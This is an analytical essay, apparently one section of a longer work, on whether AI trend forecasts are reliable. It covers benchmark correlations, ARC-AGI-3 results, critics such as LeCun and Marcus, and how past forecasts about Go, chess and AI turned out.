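Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think the main weakness of trend forecasts is that nobody knows how far away machine intelligence is, as we know the distance to the moon. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that a line which has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two. But people want to know what will happen when the line reaches a given level.

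Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Perplexity has fallen steadily with larger training runs, but nobody could have calculated how well a model with a given perplexity would play chess without building it and trying it. They think it is also impossible to calculate in advance the level at which an AI could kill everyone.

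Perplexity is easy to criticize because it has so little to do with anything people want done. A time horizon of a month at least refers to a month of somebody's work, but hours on METR's tasks and hours at OpenAI differ by a large factor. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* criticizes every current measure in this way. For example, if a model's chance of outscoring a rival on a mathematics test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, it has taken two equal steps on an Elo-type scale, but we can't conclude that its mathematical ability grew by the same amount each time.

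Not knowing what score an intelligent machine would need doesn't favour a late date, since that score could be just above the present level. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to give up the argument if forecasters repeatedly and correctly predicted, before anyone had trained a model, what new things it would be able to do at a given score. Ho and colleagues' formula can predict a time horizon from an ability score, but this only connects one set of tests with another.

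### Today's AI, only better

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that people who extrapolate from trends tend to imagine future AI as today's AI with higher scores, and so overlook abilities that AI has yet to develop.

His examples cover three generations of AI. In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne wrote that computers could take over a task only if a programmer could write rules for every contingency. Systems that learned from examples then proved this wrong, and because those systems mostly classified and predicted, economists began to describe AI as "prediction machines". Programs that write and draw made that description obsolete too. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do. It omitted question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming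 and mathematics, the abilities that mattered most by 2025.

Erdil thinks the economist Daron Acemoglu repeated the mistake in 2024 by forecasting that AI would raise economic output by only 0.7% over ten years. The calculation runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models can help with about 20% of tasks, and using them is worth the cost for 23% of those, which leaves 4.6%.
2. On these tasks AI cuts total costs by 15%, which raises productivity by 17.6%.
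3. The gain for the whole economy is 4.6% × 17.6%, or about 0.8%.

The 20% figure is based on the language models that existed when researchers made the estimate. If future systems could help with 80% of tasks and nothing else changed, the answer would be 3.2%.

For tasks that AI already does passably, Erdil still recommends extending the trend. For the rest, he would start from the brain, which shows that the task is possible with a known amount of computation. AI still lacks a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He assumes that the total computation needed to find one lies between what people have already used (at most about 10³⁰ operations) and 10⁴⁵, a generous upper limit for what evolution used, with every order of magnitude equally likely. If researchers cover three of those fifteen orders by 2030, they have a 20% chance of finding the algorithm. He halves this to 10% in case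 the model is wrong, then suggests that the true figure is higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

The 10% depends on spreading the probability evenly over fifteen orders of magnitude, which is a guess. Erdil's historical examples are more persuasive, although he picked forecasts that turned out too low, and Simon's 1957 forecast about the range of problems machines would handle was far too high. Together, these failed forecasts suggest that a list of what AI can do now is a poor guide to what it will do in ten years, but they don't show whether its new abilities will amount to machine intelligence. Erdil's view would look wrong if the systems of 2035 did much the same things as those of 2025, only more cheaply and reliably.

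### Tests that rise together

The best statistical evidence for the link premise is that models that do well on one test usually do well on others, including tests of different subjects. Epoch AI compared models' rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The median was 0.79 for pairs of tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. If a single general ability explains these results, rising scores on existing tests are evidence of improvement on untested tasks.

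Psychologists found the same pattern in people in 1904 and called the common factor "general intelligence". They measure it by looking for the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between individuals as possible. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, this sum accounts for a share of

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

Four unrelated tests would give 25%, and four tests that all correlate with one another at 0.9 would give 92.5%. The share is typically 40 to 60% in people and usually higher in language models. Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found 66% across 591 models, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% across 156 models and ten tests.

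Neither result settles much, because ten nearly identical tests would produce a strong common factor even if models could do nothing else. Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence" because their tests were so alike. The later paper similarly concludes that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing.

Release dates cause a bigger problem. Suppose two abilities are unrelated, but developers improve both by one unit a year, and individual models typically lie one unit above or below the average for their date. Among models released evenly over six years, the two scores will correlate at 0.75, because newer models tend to be better at both. Among models released in a single year, the correlation is 0.08. Epoch warns that a wide range of release dates inflates its correlations, and this example gives a figure close to Epoch's 0.73 without assuming any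 general ability.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removes some of this effect by separating models by period. On four tests, the common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Krakauer interprets this as growing specialisation. But with only four models, scores can vary in at most three independent ways, so the common factor would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

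Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark results. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so improving it makes a model better at all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. The essay finds slight evidence for the contingent world. After the common factor, the next largest pattern in the scores is strength at using computers to carry out tasks combined with weaker vision and advanced mathematics, and Anthropic's Claude models show it most strongly. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and the improvement apparently did not carry over to mathematics.

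Machines could become intelligent in either world. In the contingent one, developers would have to supply data and computing power for every ability, so progress would depend on investment, and a rising average would be little evidence about abilities that nobody had invested in. The essay suggests looking for an unusual test that models can't have been trained for, and checking whether scores on it follow the common factor.

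### ARC-AGI-3

The closest thing to such a test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation, a nonprofit, would call a system generally intelligent if it could learn everything people can, at least as efficiently. In each game, as *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished it on their first encounter.

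The foundation's earlier puzzles had probably leaked into models' training data. In tests on them, the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour numbering, though nobody had supplied it. Developers can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train on those. To guard against such practice, the foundation published only 25 easier games for ARC-AGI-3 and kept private another 110 that work differently. It also ruled out software written specially for the games. One such program raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

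The score rewards learning quickly. If a good human player finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a actions, the model's score for that level is (h/a)², so a model that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. Later levels count for more, and the first level of a five-level game is worth a fifteenth of the total. A model that finished only the first level of every game, using 3.7 times as many actions as the human, would score about 0.5%.

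That score, by Opus 4.6, was the best in March 2026. *ARC Prize 2025*, the foundation's report on its previous contest, had said that success would require "new AI capabilities", and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, concluded from early results that even good reasoning systems lacked the capacity for autonomous learning central to human intelligence. The next models' scores, which ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives as 0.43% and 0.18%, seemed to support this. By the end of July, however, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

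All these scores come from much the same minimal setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself from one turn to the next. Astra scored 99.9% with software that also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, so some of the earlier failures were due to limited memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

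The foundation had also expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines, even once machines could finish the games. With its memory preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels. The people who knew the test best had therefore misjudged which ability would be slow to improve. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that nobody can tell such things from a graph.

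The history of the ARC series also shows that the first-step fallacy applied to one way of building models, but not to the whole field. The first ARC test appeared in 2019, and for five years larger training runs hardly improved scores on it. Models without step-by-step reasoning still did poorly on it in 2026, so the puzzles were out of reach for that method. Scores rose when developers added reasoning.

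Yet the foundation says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world outside them. Astra's 62.7% run cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games in that part of the test, whereas human testers cost about $13 per game before bonuses. Only OpenAI knows whether it trained Astra on games of this kind.

If the jump reflected a large gain in general ability, other scores should have jumped too. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same as its predecessor. Astra did better on long knowledge-work tasks and made up fewer answers on a knowledge test, but it did worse on a test weighted by the economic value of tasks. Artificial Analysis released a harder version of the index the following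 day, and any such total depends on which tests go into it. Still, the mixed results fit the contingent world better than the deep one.

Every ARC test has started with low scores because its designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. How long each test lasts is more informative. The first lasted about five years and the third about six months. If scores on the next one stayed low for years while other scores kept climbing, that would count against the link premise. If designers could no longer find such tasks, that would be strong evidence for the premise.

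### The physical world and the unfamiliar case

Yann LeCun, who helped invent the neural networks behind modern image recognition, maintains that language models will not lead to human-like intelligence. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that he repeated this in Paris in September 2026, two weeks after Astra's results. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) says he left Meta to build "world models", systems that learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings, at his own company, AMI Labs. His company gives him a commercial interest in this view, just as OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest in the opposite one.

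In a talk in Seoul in October, LeCun agreed that language models are excellent at programming and mathematics, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He said this is because those subjects consist of predictable sequences, unlike most of the physical world. No robot can do a new task without training for it, and no car can drive itself everywhere, yet a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice.

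He supports this with a calculation, which the Vietnamese site CafeF retells in *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi* (2026). A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (pieces of words) of about three bytes each, or up to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, for a total of 115 terabytes. So a small child has taken in as much data through the eyes alone as the largest models get from nearly all public text. The comparison shows that vision is also a rich source of data, but it doesn't show that intelligence requires vision, because people born blind get almost none of this data and become as intelligent as anyone else.

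Astra's games are only partly relevant to LeCun's view. The model worked out the rules of unfamiliar surroundings and used them to plan, which is roughly what he wants world models to do, but it did so in a simple world that changes only when the player moves. LeCun has said clearly what is missing. It would count heavily against his view if a robot controlled by a language model did unfamiliar housework without training, or if a car learned to drive anywhere after a few hours of practice.

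It is less clear that machine intelligence needs those abilities. An AI that did the work of lawyers, programmers and mathematicians but couldn't drive would already do much of the intellectual work people do. LeCun's objection matters for the link premise only if such work depends on understanding the physical world. It plausibly does in engineering and surgery, but less obviously in law. If AI kept succeeding at mathematics but failed at engineering design, that would support LeCun, while equal progress in both would suggest that text and simulation are enough.

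Another critic, the psychologist Gary Marcus, disputed in September 2026 that Astra is a general intelligence, the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported. He has argued for decades that neural networks perform well on cases similar to their training examples but unreliably on others. The ring attack that defeats superhuman Go programs is a good example. Defenders of the link between rising scores and intelligence can point to ARC-AGI-3's private games, which differ from the public ones. Marcus can answer that nobody outside the companies knows what the models trained on. A test that no developer had heard of before the model was finished would be fairer to both sides.

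### Research that has no score

Most tests of whether AI can do research give it a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to real research. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles a model's training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for use of the model and further credit for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results on the conference's scale of 1 to 6.

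They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

What went wrong was mostly judgement:

- The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, and dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
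- Both left more than half of their budget for the model unspent, although their papers fell short of their own standard.
- AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats, and did not rethink the work.
- Both papers broke the conference's page limit.

A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions.

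Someone who trusts the trend in time horizons can reply that both failures were to be expected. The original papers took months, and if each represents about 500 hours of work, METR's formula (with β = 1) gives a model with a 50-hour time horizon about a 9% chance of success on each. Kirgis and colleagues can answer that the agents accepted inadequate work and stopped early, rather than running out of time or losing their way in a long task. A longer time horizon on tasks with automatic checks might not fix that. METR also found that none of the models' designs for new AI tests were useful, which gives this answer some support.

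The evidence is still slight. It comes from two papers, and the reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the work. Nobody gave a human researcher the same six days for comparison. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended and how much is raising a score, which agents do well.

They plan to repeat the test on more papers with stronger models. If reviewers still gave scores of 1 and 2 after time horizons had grown tenfold, that would be good evidence that time horizons don't measure something required for research. Regular acceptances would show that agents had acquired whatever had been missing, whether or not anyone had found a new idea.

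## Checking trend forecasts against what happened

Anyone can check a forecast once its date has passed, even if people still disagree about how long a trend will last or what a higher score would mean. Go is a good first example because between 1997 and 2014 several well-informed people predicted when a program would beat the best human players, and a program did so in March 2016.

### How to score a forecast

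Checking a forecast starts with establishing what the forecaster said would happen and when. Armstrong and colleagues mention a paper that predicts an AI "Omega point" in 2040, and note that readers must study it carefully to learn what would count as one. They also warn against the debater's habit of broadening an opponent's claim while narrowing one's own.

The check should use only what people knew when they made the forecast. This is easy to get wrong because measurements are often revised later. METR's January 2026 revision, for example, changed the time horizon estimates for models released years earlier.

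A forecast also needs to be compared with a simple one, such as "nothing will change" or "it will keep changing at the same rate", because a forecast can be right without taking any skill, as when someone predicts rain in a city where it rains every day.

If the forecaster gave a probability p, the usual measure is the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Many forecasters give only a rough date. One way to score "about m years" is to treat m as the median and assume the same risk every year, which makes the chance of the event within t years

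1 − 2^(−t/m).

Finally, one should score every forecast, not just the memorable ones. A reporter recorded the most famous wrong forecast about Go in 1997 and repeated it in 2016, in an article that the Deccan Herald reprinted. Few people now quote the optimistic guesses that computer Go enthusiasts also made in 1997.

### A hundred years, or ten

Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast in Princeton, made the famous forecast in The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997). He said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer", because a reasonably intelligent person could learn to beat every existing program in a few months.

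One could make a trend forecast from the same article's estimate that a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead in Go. Cutting that to three minutes takes a speedup of about 260,000, or 18 doublings, which at one doubling every two years gives 2033. That forecast would have been 17 years too late, but much closer than Hut's. The argument for it would also have been poor because, as the article notes, such a search would give the computer no real advantage without a good way to judge the final positions.

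Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, knew far more about computer Go than Hut did. In May 2014, 22 months before a machine won without a handicap, he told Wired that it would take "maybe ten years", and added that he didn't like making predictions.

Hut missed by about 81 years and Coulom by about eight, but they did equally badly if each forecast is read as a constant chance of a win per year. Hut's forecast then implies a 12% chance of a win within the 19 years it took, and Coulom's implies a 12% chance within 22 months, so both get a Brier score of 0.77. Events given a 12% chance do sometimes happen, so neither miss proves the forecaster was unreasonable.

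In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year and, if this continued, might beat the world champion in about a decade. The rate was about right, but it implied an earlier date. Programs were already beating 9-dan professionals when given four handicap stones, and each stone is worth about one dan. Even if the world champion was a stone or two stronger than those professionals, programs improving at that rate would have caught up well before 2024.

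Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) were more cautious in *Go-bot, go*. They said that progress had slowed and that programs would "eventually" match the human grand masters, a forecast that can't be scored because it gives no date. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) reports that "experts" had predicted at least another ten years, but this can't be scored either, because the post doesn't name the experts or say when they made the prediction. Google also had an interest in making its result look surprising.

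### John Tromp's bet

People who bet on a forecast have to agree on its terms. In 1997 the programmer Darren Cook asked Go programmers and others when a program would first reach 1 dan. John Tromp, a Dutch 1-kyu player, thought their answers were too optimistic. According to computer-go.info, Tromp offered to bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, and Cook accepted.

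In the match, played in London in the last days of December 2010, Tromp beat The Many Faces of Go four games to none. American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012) announced a second match, against Zen, for January 2012. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) reports that Tromp lost it three games to one.

Tromp clearly won the bet, but that didn't settle whether a 1-dan program existed by 2011. He had improved to 2 dan in the meantime, so he was harder to beat than in 1997. Zen had already reached 3 dan on KGS, an internet Go server where ranks are slightly weaker than in Europe. Before the match, computer-go.info noted that this rating implied Zen should be able to beat Tromp, but Zen's author had decided not to enter it. The optimists were therefore probably right that a 1-dan program would exist by 2011.

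Someone who relied on the trend would have lost the bet. HandTalk played at about 6 kyu in 1997, and programs had been gaining about a stone a year. At that rate, a program would have matched Tromp's 1997 strength by 2002 and his 2-dan strength by 2004. Zen did not beat him until 2012. The other forecasts about Go were too pessimistic, but the trend forecast was too optimistic because the programs of the early 2000s hardly improved as computers got faster.

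### Right date, wrong reason

Feng-Hsiung Hsu, one of the builders of Deep Blue, got the date right. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), Hsu predicted that someone could build a Go machine of world-champion strength within ten years by the brute-force methods that had worked in chess. He gave unusually detailed reasons:

- Two kinds of pruning would shrink the search. Besides alpha-beta pruning, the program would use null-move pruning, which asks whether a position would still be good if the player passed, and skips further analysis if it would. Together they reduce 200 choices to about four.
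- Judging a final position would still take up to a million further positions, to work out which groups survive. The program would save work by storing the result of each local fight and reusing it.
- Better chips would make a single-chip machine 100 times as fast as Deep Blue. Using 480 of these chips would add another factor of 100, and ten years of Moore's law a third.

The last step gives a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue, which is roughly enough for the second. AlphaGo won well within the ten years, but with far less search. DeepMind's paper in *Nature* reported that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in its match against Fan Hui than Deep Blue did against Kasparov. Hsu had therefore overestimated the amount of search needed by a factor of more than a billion. He had also doubted that Monte Carlo methods would play a significant role, but AlphaGo used them.

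Someone who scored forecasts only on their dates would trust Hsu's next one more than Coulom's. But Coulom had invented the search method that AlphaGo built on, and the article that quoted him raised the possibility that programs had stalled again and needed a second breakthrough as large as his. That described the problem well, and neural networks provided the breakthrough within two years.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to test the reasoning behind a trend forecast separately from its date. They imagine that history had gone slightly differently and ask whether the forecast would still have come true. Moore's law passes fairly well, since it is hard to think of small changes that would have broken it while technological civilisation and free markets lasted. They judge the economist Robin Hanson's forecast less favourably. He uses the dates of earlier great transformations, such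 as farming and industry, to predict another one, but a different climate or less coal in Europe could have changed those dates considerably.

Hsu's forecast does badly on this test, because there is little reason to think that brute force would have beaten Lee Sedol by 2017 without neural networks. The date itself holds up better, since a program would probably still have beaten the best players without DeepMind, perhaps a few years later. computer-go.info reports that programmers began considering neural networks for Go late in 2014, and Facebook published its own program in the same month as DeepMind.

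### What a straight line would have predicted

In 2005 a forecaster could have extrapolated from the Ing Foundation's prize matches for Go programs. Programs won with 17 handicap stones in 1991 and 11 in 1997, a gain of one stone a year. The trainees they beat were about 6 dan, three stones weaker than a top professional, so in 1997 programs were 14 stones behind top professionals. At one stone a year, they would have caught up in 2011.

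But no program won a prize at a smaller handicap before the contest ended. If we assume programs still needed 11 stones in 2000, the rate of improvement falls to two thirds of a stone a year, and the remaining 14 stones take until 2021. Programs did even worse against people who knew how to exploit them. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* says that in 1998 very strong players could still win after giving 25 to 30 stones. On that evidence, programs had barely improved on those of 1983, which later estimates put at 20 kyu, and the trend never reaches an even game. So a forecaster in 2005 could have predicted an even game in 2011, in 2021 or never.

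By mid-2013 the data were much better. Go programs had beaten professionals with handicaps of nine and then seven stones in 2008, six in 2010, five in 2011, and four in both 2012 and 2013. The British Go Association also lists a win by Zen with three stones in June 2013. A least-squares line through these seven wins falls by 1.04 stones a year and reaches zero in mid-2016. Allowing for the professionals' different grades moves that date by less than half a year.

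| Forecast | Made | Date for beating the best players | Compared with March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut | 1997 | 2097 or later | at least 81 years late |
| Line through the prize matches | 2005 | 2011, 2021 or never | 5 years early to infinitely late |
| Hsu | 2007 | by 2017 | right |
| Line through wins against professionals | 2013 | mid-2016 | a few months late |
| Coulom | 2014 | about 2024 | 8 years late |
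| Bostrom | 2014 | about 2024 | 8 years late |

The 2013 line deserves less credit than it seems to. It uses only games that programs won, although professionals won many others at the same handicaps. It also relies on exhibition games, and the British Go Association says it isn't clear how seriously the professionals took them. Adding Crazy Stone's four-stone win of March 2014 moves the forecast date to mid-2017, and the three-stone loss a year later would have made a careful forecaster doubt the line altogether. Nobody is on record as having published the line at the time, and it is much easier to find a line that fits once the outcome is known.

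The programs also didn't follow the trend line. They stayed at about four stones for two years, until AlphaGo closed the whole gap at once. According to Google, it beat the other leading programs even after giving them four free moves. The Future of Life Institute reports that Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, called its victory over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength". Although the jump followed two years of little progress, it came roughly when the trend since 2008 suggested it would.

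The forecast for chess was a clearer success. Pascutto recalls that in 1989 Hsu graphed the speed of chess computers against their strength and predicted what it would take to beat the world champion, which Deep Blue later did. Measurements had shown that each extra move of look-ahead added 200 to 300 rating points, so Hsu only had to ask whether that gain would continue up to champion level. It partly did, and better scoring of positions made up the rest. Pascutto writes that in 2006 Go programs were so far behind the human champions that nobody would have drawn such a graph. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* similarly calls AlphaGo's rise quite distinct from the path chess machines took.

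The forecasts also differed over what a win would mean. The New York Times wrote in 1997 that a program beating a human Go champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing. This link premise failed, because the program that beat Lee Sedol could only play Go. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* had already expressed disappointment with Zen, because its writer had hoped that building a strong Go program would require learning how people think.

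### A hold-out test on METR's trend

METR published its trend in March 2025, when the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about an hour. METR's line had a doubling time of about 207 days. A model released d days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet should then have a horizon of

60 × 2^(d/207) minutes.

| Model | Days later | Trend forecast | Measured | Measured ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
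| o3 | 51 | 1.2 hours | 2 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 164 | 1.7 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 2.5 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 346 | 3.2 hours | 11 hours 59 minutes | 3.8 |

The forecast was too low every time. At the forecast rate, models would have reached 12 hours in March 2027, but Claude Opus 4.6 got there about 13 months earlier.

The trend still did far better than assuming no change, which would have been wrong by a factor of 12. Extrapolating the faster growth since 2024, with a doubling roughly every four months, would have given 7.1 hours for February 2026, too low by a factor of 1.7. METR had raised the possibility at the time that this faster growth would continue.

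METR changed its methods between the forecast and the result, which makes the two harder to compare. The doubling time of 207 days comes from the old set of tasks, while all the readings in the table come from the new one. If the new tasks raised Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 55%, as they did GPT-5's, its reading on the old ones would have been about 7.7 hours. Leaving out the public tasks or fitting other reasonable curves lowers the published reading by a similar amount. The first three measured values in the table also predate METR's correction of March 2026.

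Any single adjustment to Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon still leaves it at more than twice the 3.2-hour forecast, and only several combined could bring it close. The confidence interval is very wide, at 5 to 66 hours, but even its lower end is above the forecast. The forecast's starting point is also uncertain. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was at the top of its own interval, the forecast rises to 5.6 hours.

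By Farmer and Lafond's measure, a miss by a factor of 3.8 is about five typical errors if the time horizon is as noisy as the cost of transistors, and about one and a half if it is as noisy as the cost of DNA sequencing. So either the rate of growth changed or the time horizon is one of the noisier quantities that people try to extrapolate. The first seems more likely, because the forecast missed in the same direction for all four models. But the four results aren't independent, since METR tested the models on the same tasks and the later models built on the same advance in reasoning.

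### Early forecasts of intelligent machines

Forecasts of machine intelligence itself, by contrast, have mostly been too optimistic. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, as Hsu points out. Two broader forecasts were also badly wrong. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation.

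Simon and Minsky had watched the first programs prove theorems and solve puzzles, and judged that other abilities would follow. Neither was extending a measured trend, so their failed forecasts are better evidence about expert judgement from a few early successes than about trend extrapolation.

Alan Turing's 1950 forecast is closer to a trend argument. He expected that in about fifty years, computers with a memory of about a billion bits would fool an average questioner 30% of the time after five minutes of conversation. He was right about the memory, since an ordinary home computer had about that much (125 megabytes) in 2000, but convincing conversation took roughly another quarter of a century.

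The bad forecasts would have been hard to identify in advance. Armstrong and colleagues examined the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, at which ten scientists hoped to make significant progress on language, abstraction and learning in one summer. They concluded that, by every reasonable measure, the proposal should have been much more reliable than Dreyfus's criticism from outside the field, but Dreyfus's criticism proved more reliable. They also found that predicted dates for machine intelligence vary widely, with no visible difference between experts' predictions and other people's.

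### Graded forecasts

Ray Kurzweil is the best-known forecaster to work from trends, and he has made enough dated predictions to grade. In 2010 he graded himself and counted 127 of 147 (86%) as entirely or essentially correct. Armstrong and colleagues asked volunteers to assess the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and the volunteers judged fewer than half correct. The researchers considered that surprisingly good for forecasts made ten years ahead, but concluded that Kurzweil's self-assessment was very inaccurate. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, the volunteers judged more than half plainly false.

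The gap between 86% and less than half is a good reason not to let forecasters grade their own predictions, although the two sets of predictions overlap heavily rather than match exactly. The decline in accuracy from 2009 to 2019 is what one would expect if errors accumulate over longer forecasts.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, describes very fast progress month by month, so it is easy to check. In February 2026 its writers graded the first year themselves and found that measured quantities had advanced at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the events it described were on schedule. For example, the scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, and the actual top score in August was about 75%. At 65% of the predicted pace, something expected two years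 after publication would happen after about three. That is a fairly small error for such an aggressive forecast, although one year is a short test and the scenario predicts its fastest progress later.

Panels of forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier questions) about AI. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. On this question the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the specialists' is 0.84, both worse than Hut's. Both groups also underestimated progress on several standard tests.

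That is a serious failure by people who are usually good at forecasting, but it is weaker evidence than it would be if the questions were independent. They all depended on how fast language models would improve over the same three years, so a forecaster who was wrong about one was likely to be wrong about the rest.

The forecasting site Metaculus's median date for the "first general AI system" moved from 2031 in December 2024 to October 2032 in July 2026, a delay of between one and two years, while scores on nearly every test rose. There are two ordinary explanations. First, when people wait for an event and it doesn't come, the median date moves later unless they learn something that makes the event seem closer. If the yearly chance of the event is constant, the median moves one month later for every month of waiting, and 19 months had passed. Second, besides success in written tests and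 a long conversation with expert judges, the question requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, and better scores in mathematics and programming bring such a robot little closer.

Nobody can tell yet whether the Metaculus date is right, but its movement shows that forecasters who saw the new scores did not, on balance, take them as reasons to expect that particular system sooner.

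### Other technologies, and plateaus that didn't come

Forecasts about AI are a small and unusual sample, and the record of technology forecasts in general is more encouraging for using trends. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by 2000. A panel that judged the list for Richard Albright in 2002 rated about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications as good and timely, but fewer than half of those in other fields. Albright thought the difference came from the long, steady fall in the cost of electronics.

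Nagy, Farmer and colleagues made a more systematic test in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies. For each past year, they fitted six proposed laws to the data up to that year and compared the predictions with what followed. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage with every doubling of total production, was the most accurate. A generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, was almost as accurate.

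Wright's law and Moore's law did almost equally well because production usually grew exponentially. If cost is proportional to Q^(−w), where Q is total production, and Q grows as e^(gt), then cost is proportional to e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law. The two make different predictions only when production stops growing at a steady rate. AI forecasters face the same ambiguity. As long as developers increase training computation by the same factor every year, a trend in time and a trend in computation fit equally well, and only a slowdown in that growth could show which to trust.

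A prediction that a trend will flatten is also a forecast, and it should be scored the same way. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander collects cases in which forecasters repeatedly and wrongly predicted that a trend would flatten. For countries with falling birth rates, the United Nations kept projecting that the decline would soon level off, but the rates kept falling at about the same pace. Year after year, the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook projected that yearly additions of solar capacity would stay about level or shrink, but they kept growing. If yearly additions grow by 25% a year and a forecaster expects them to stay flat, the forecast of additions five years ahead will be too low by a factor of about three.

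Alexander picked these cases because they are embarrassing, so they can't be used to estimate how often plateau forecasts fail. The agency's projections were also partly conditional on the policies governments had adopted or announced. But repeating the same error for years, despite having the latest figures, is hard to excuse. Simply extending the existing growth would have been more accurate than either set of projections.

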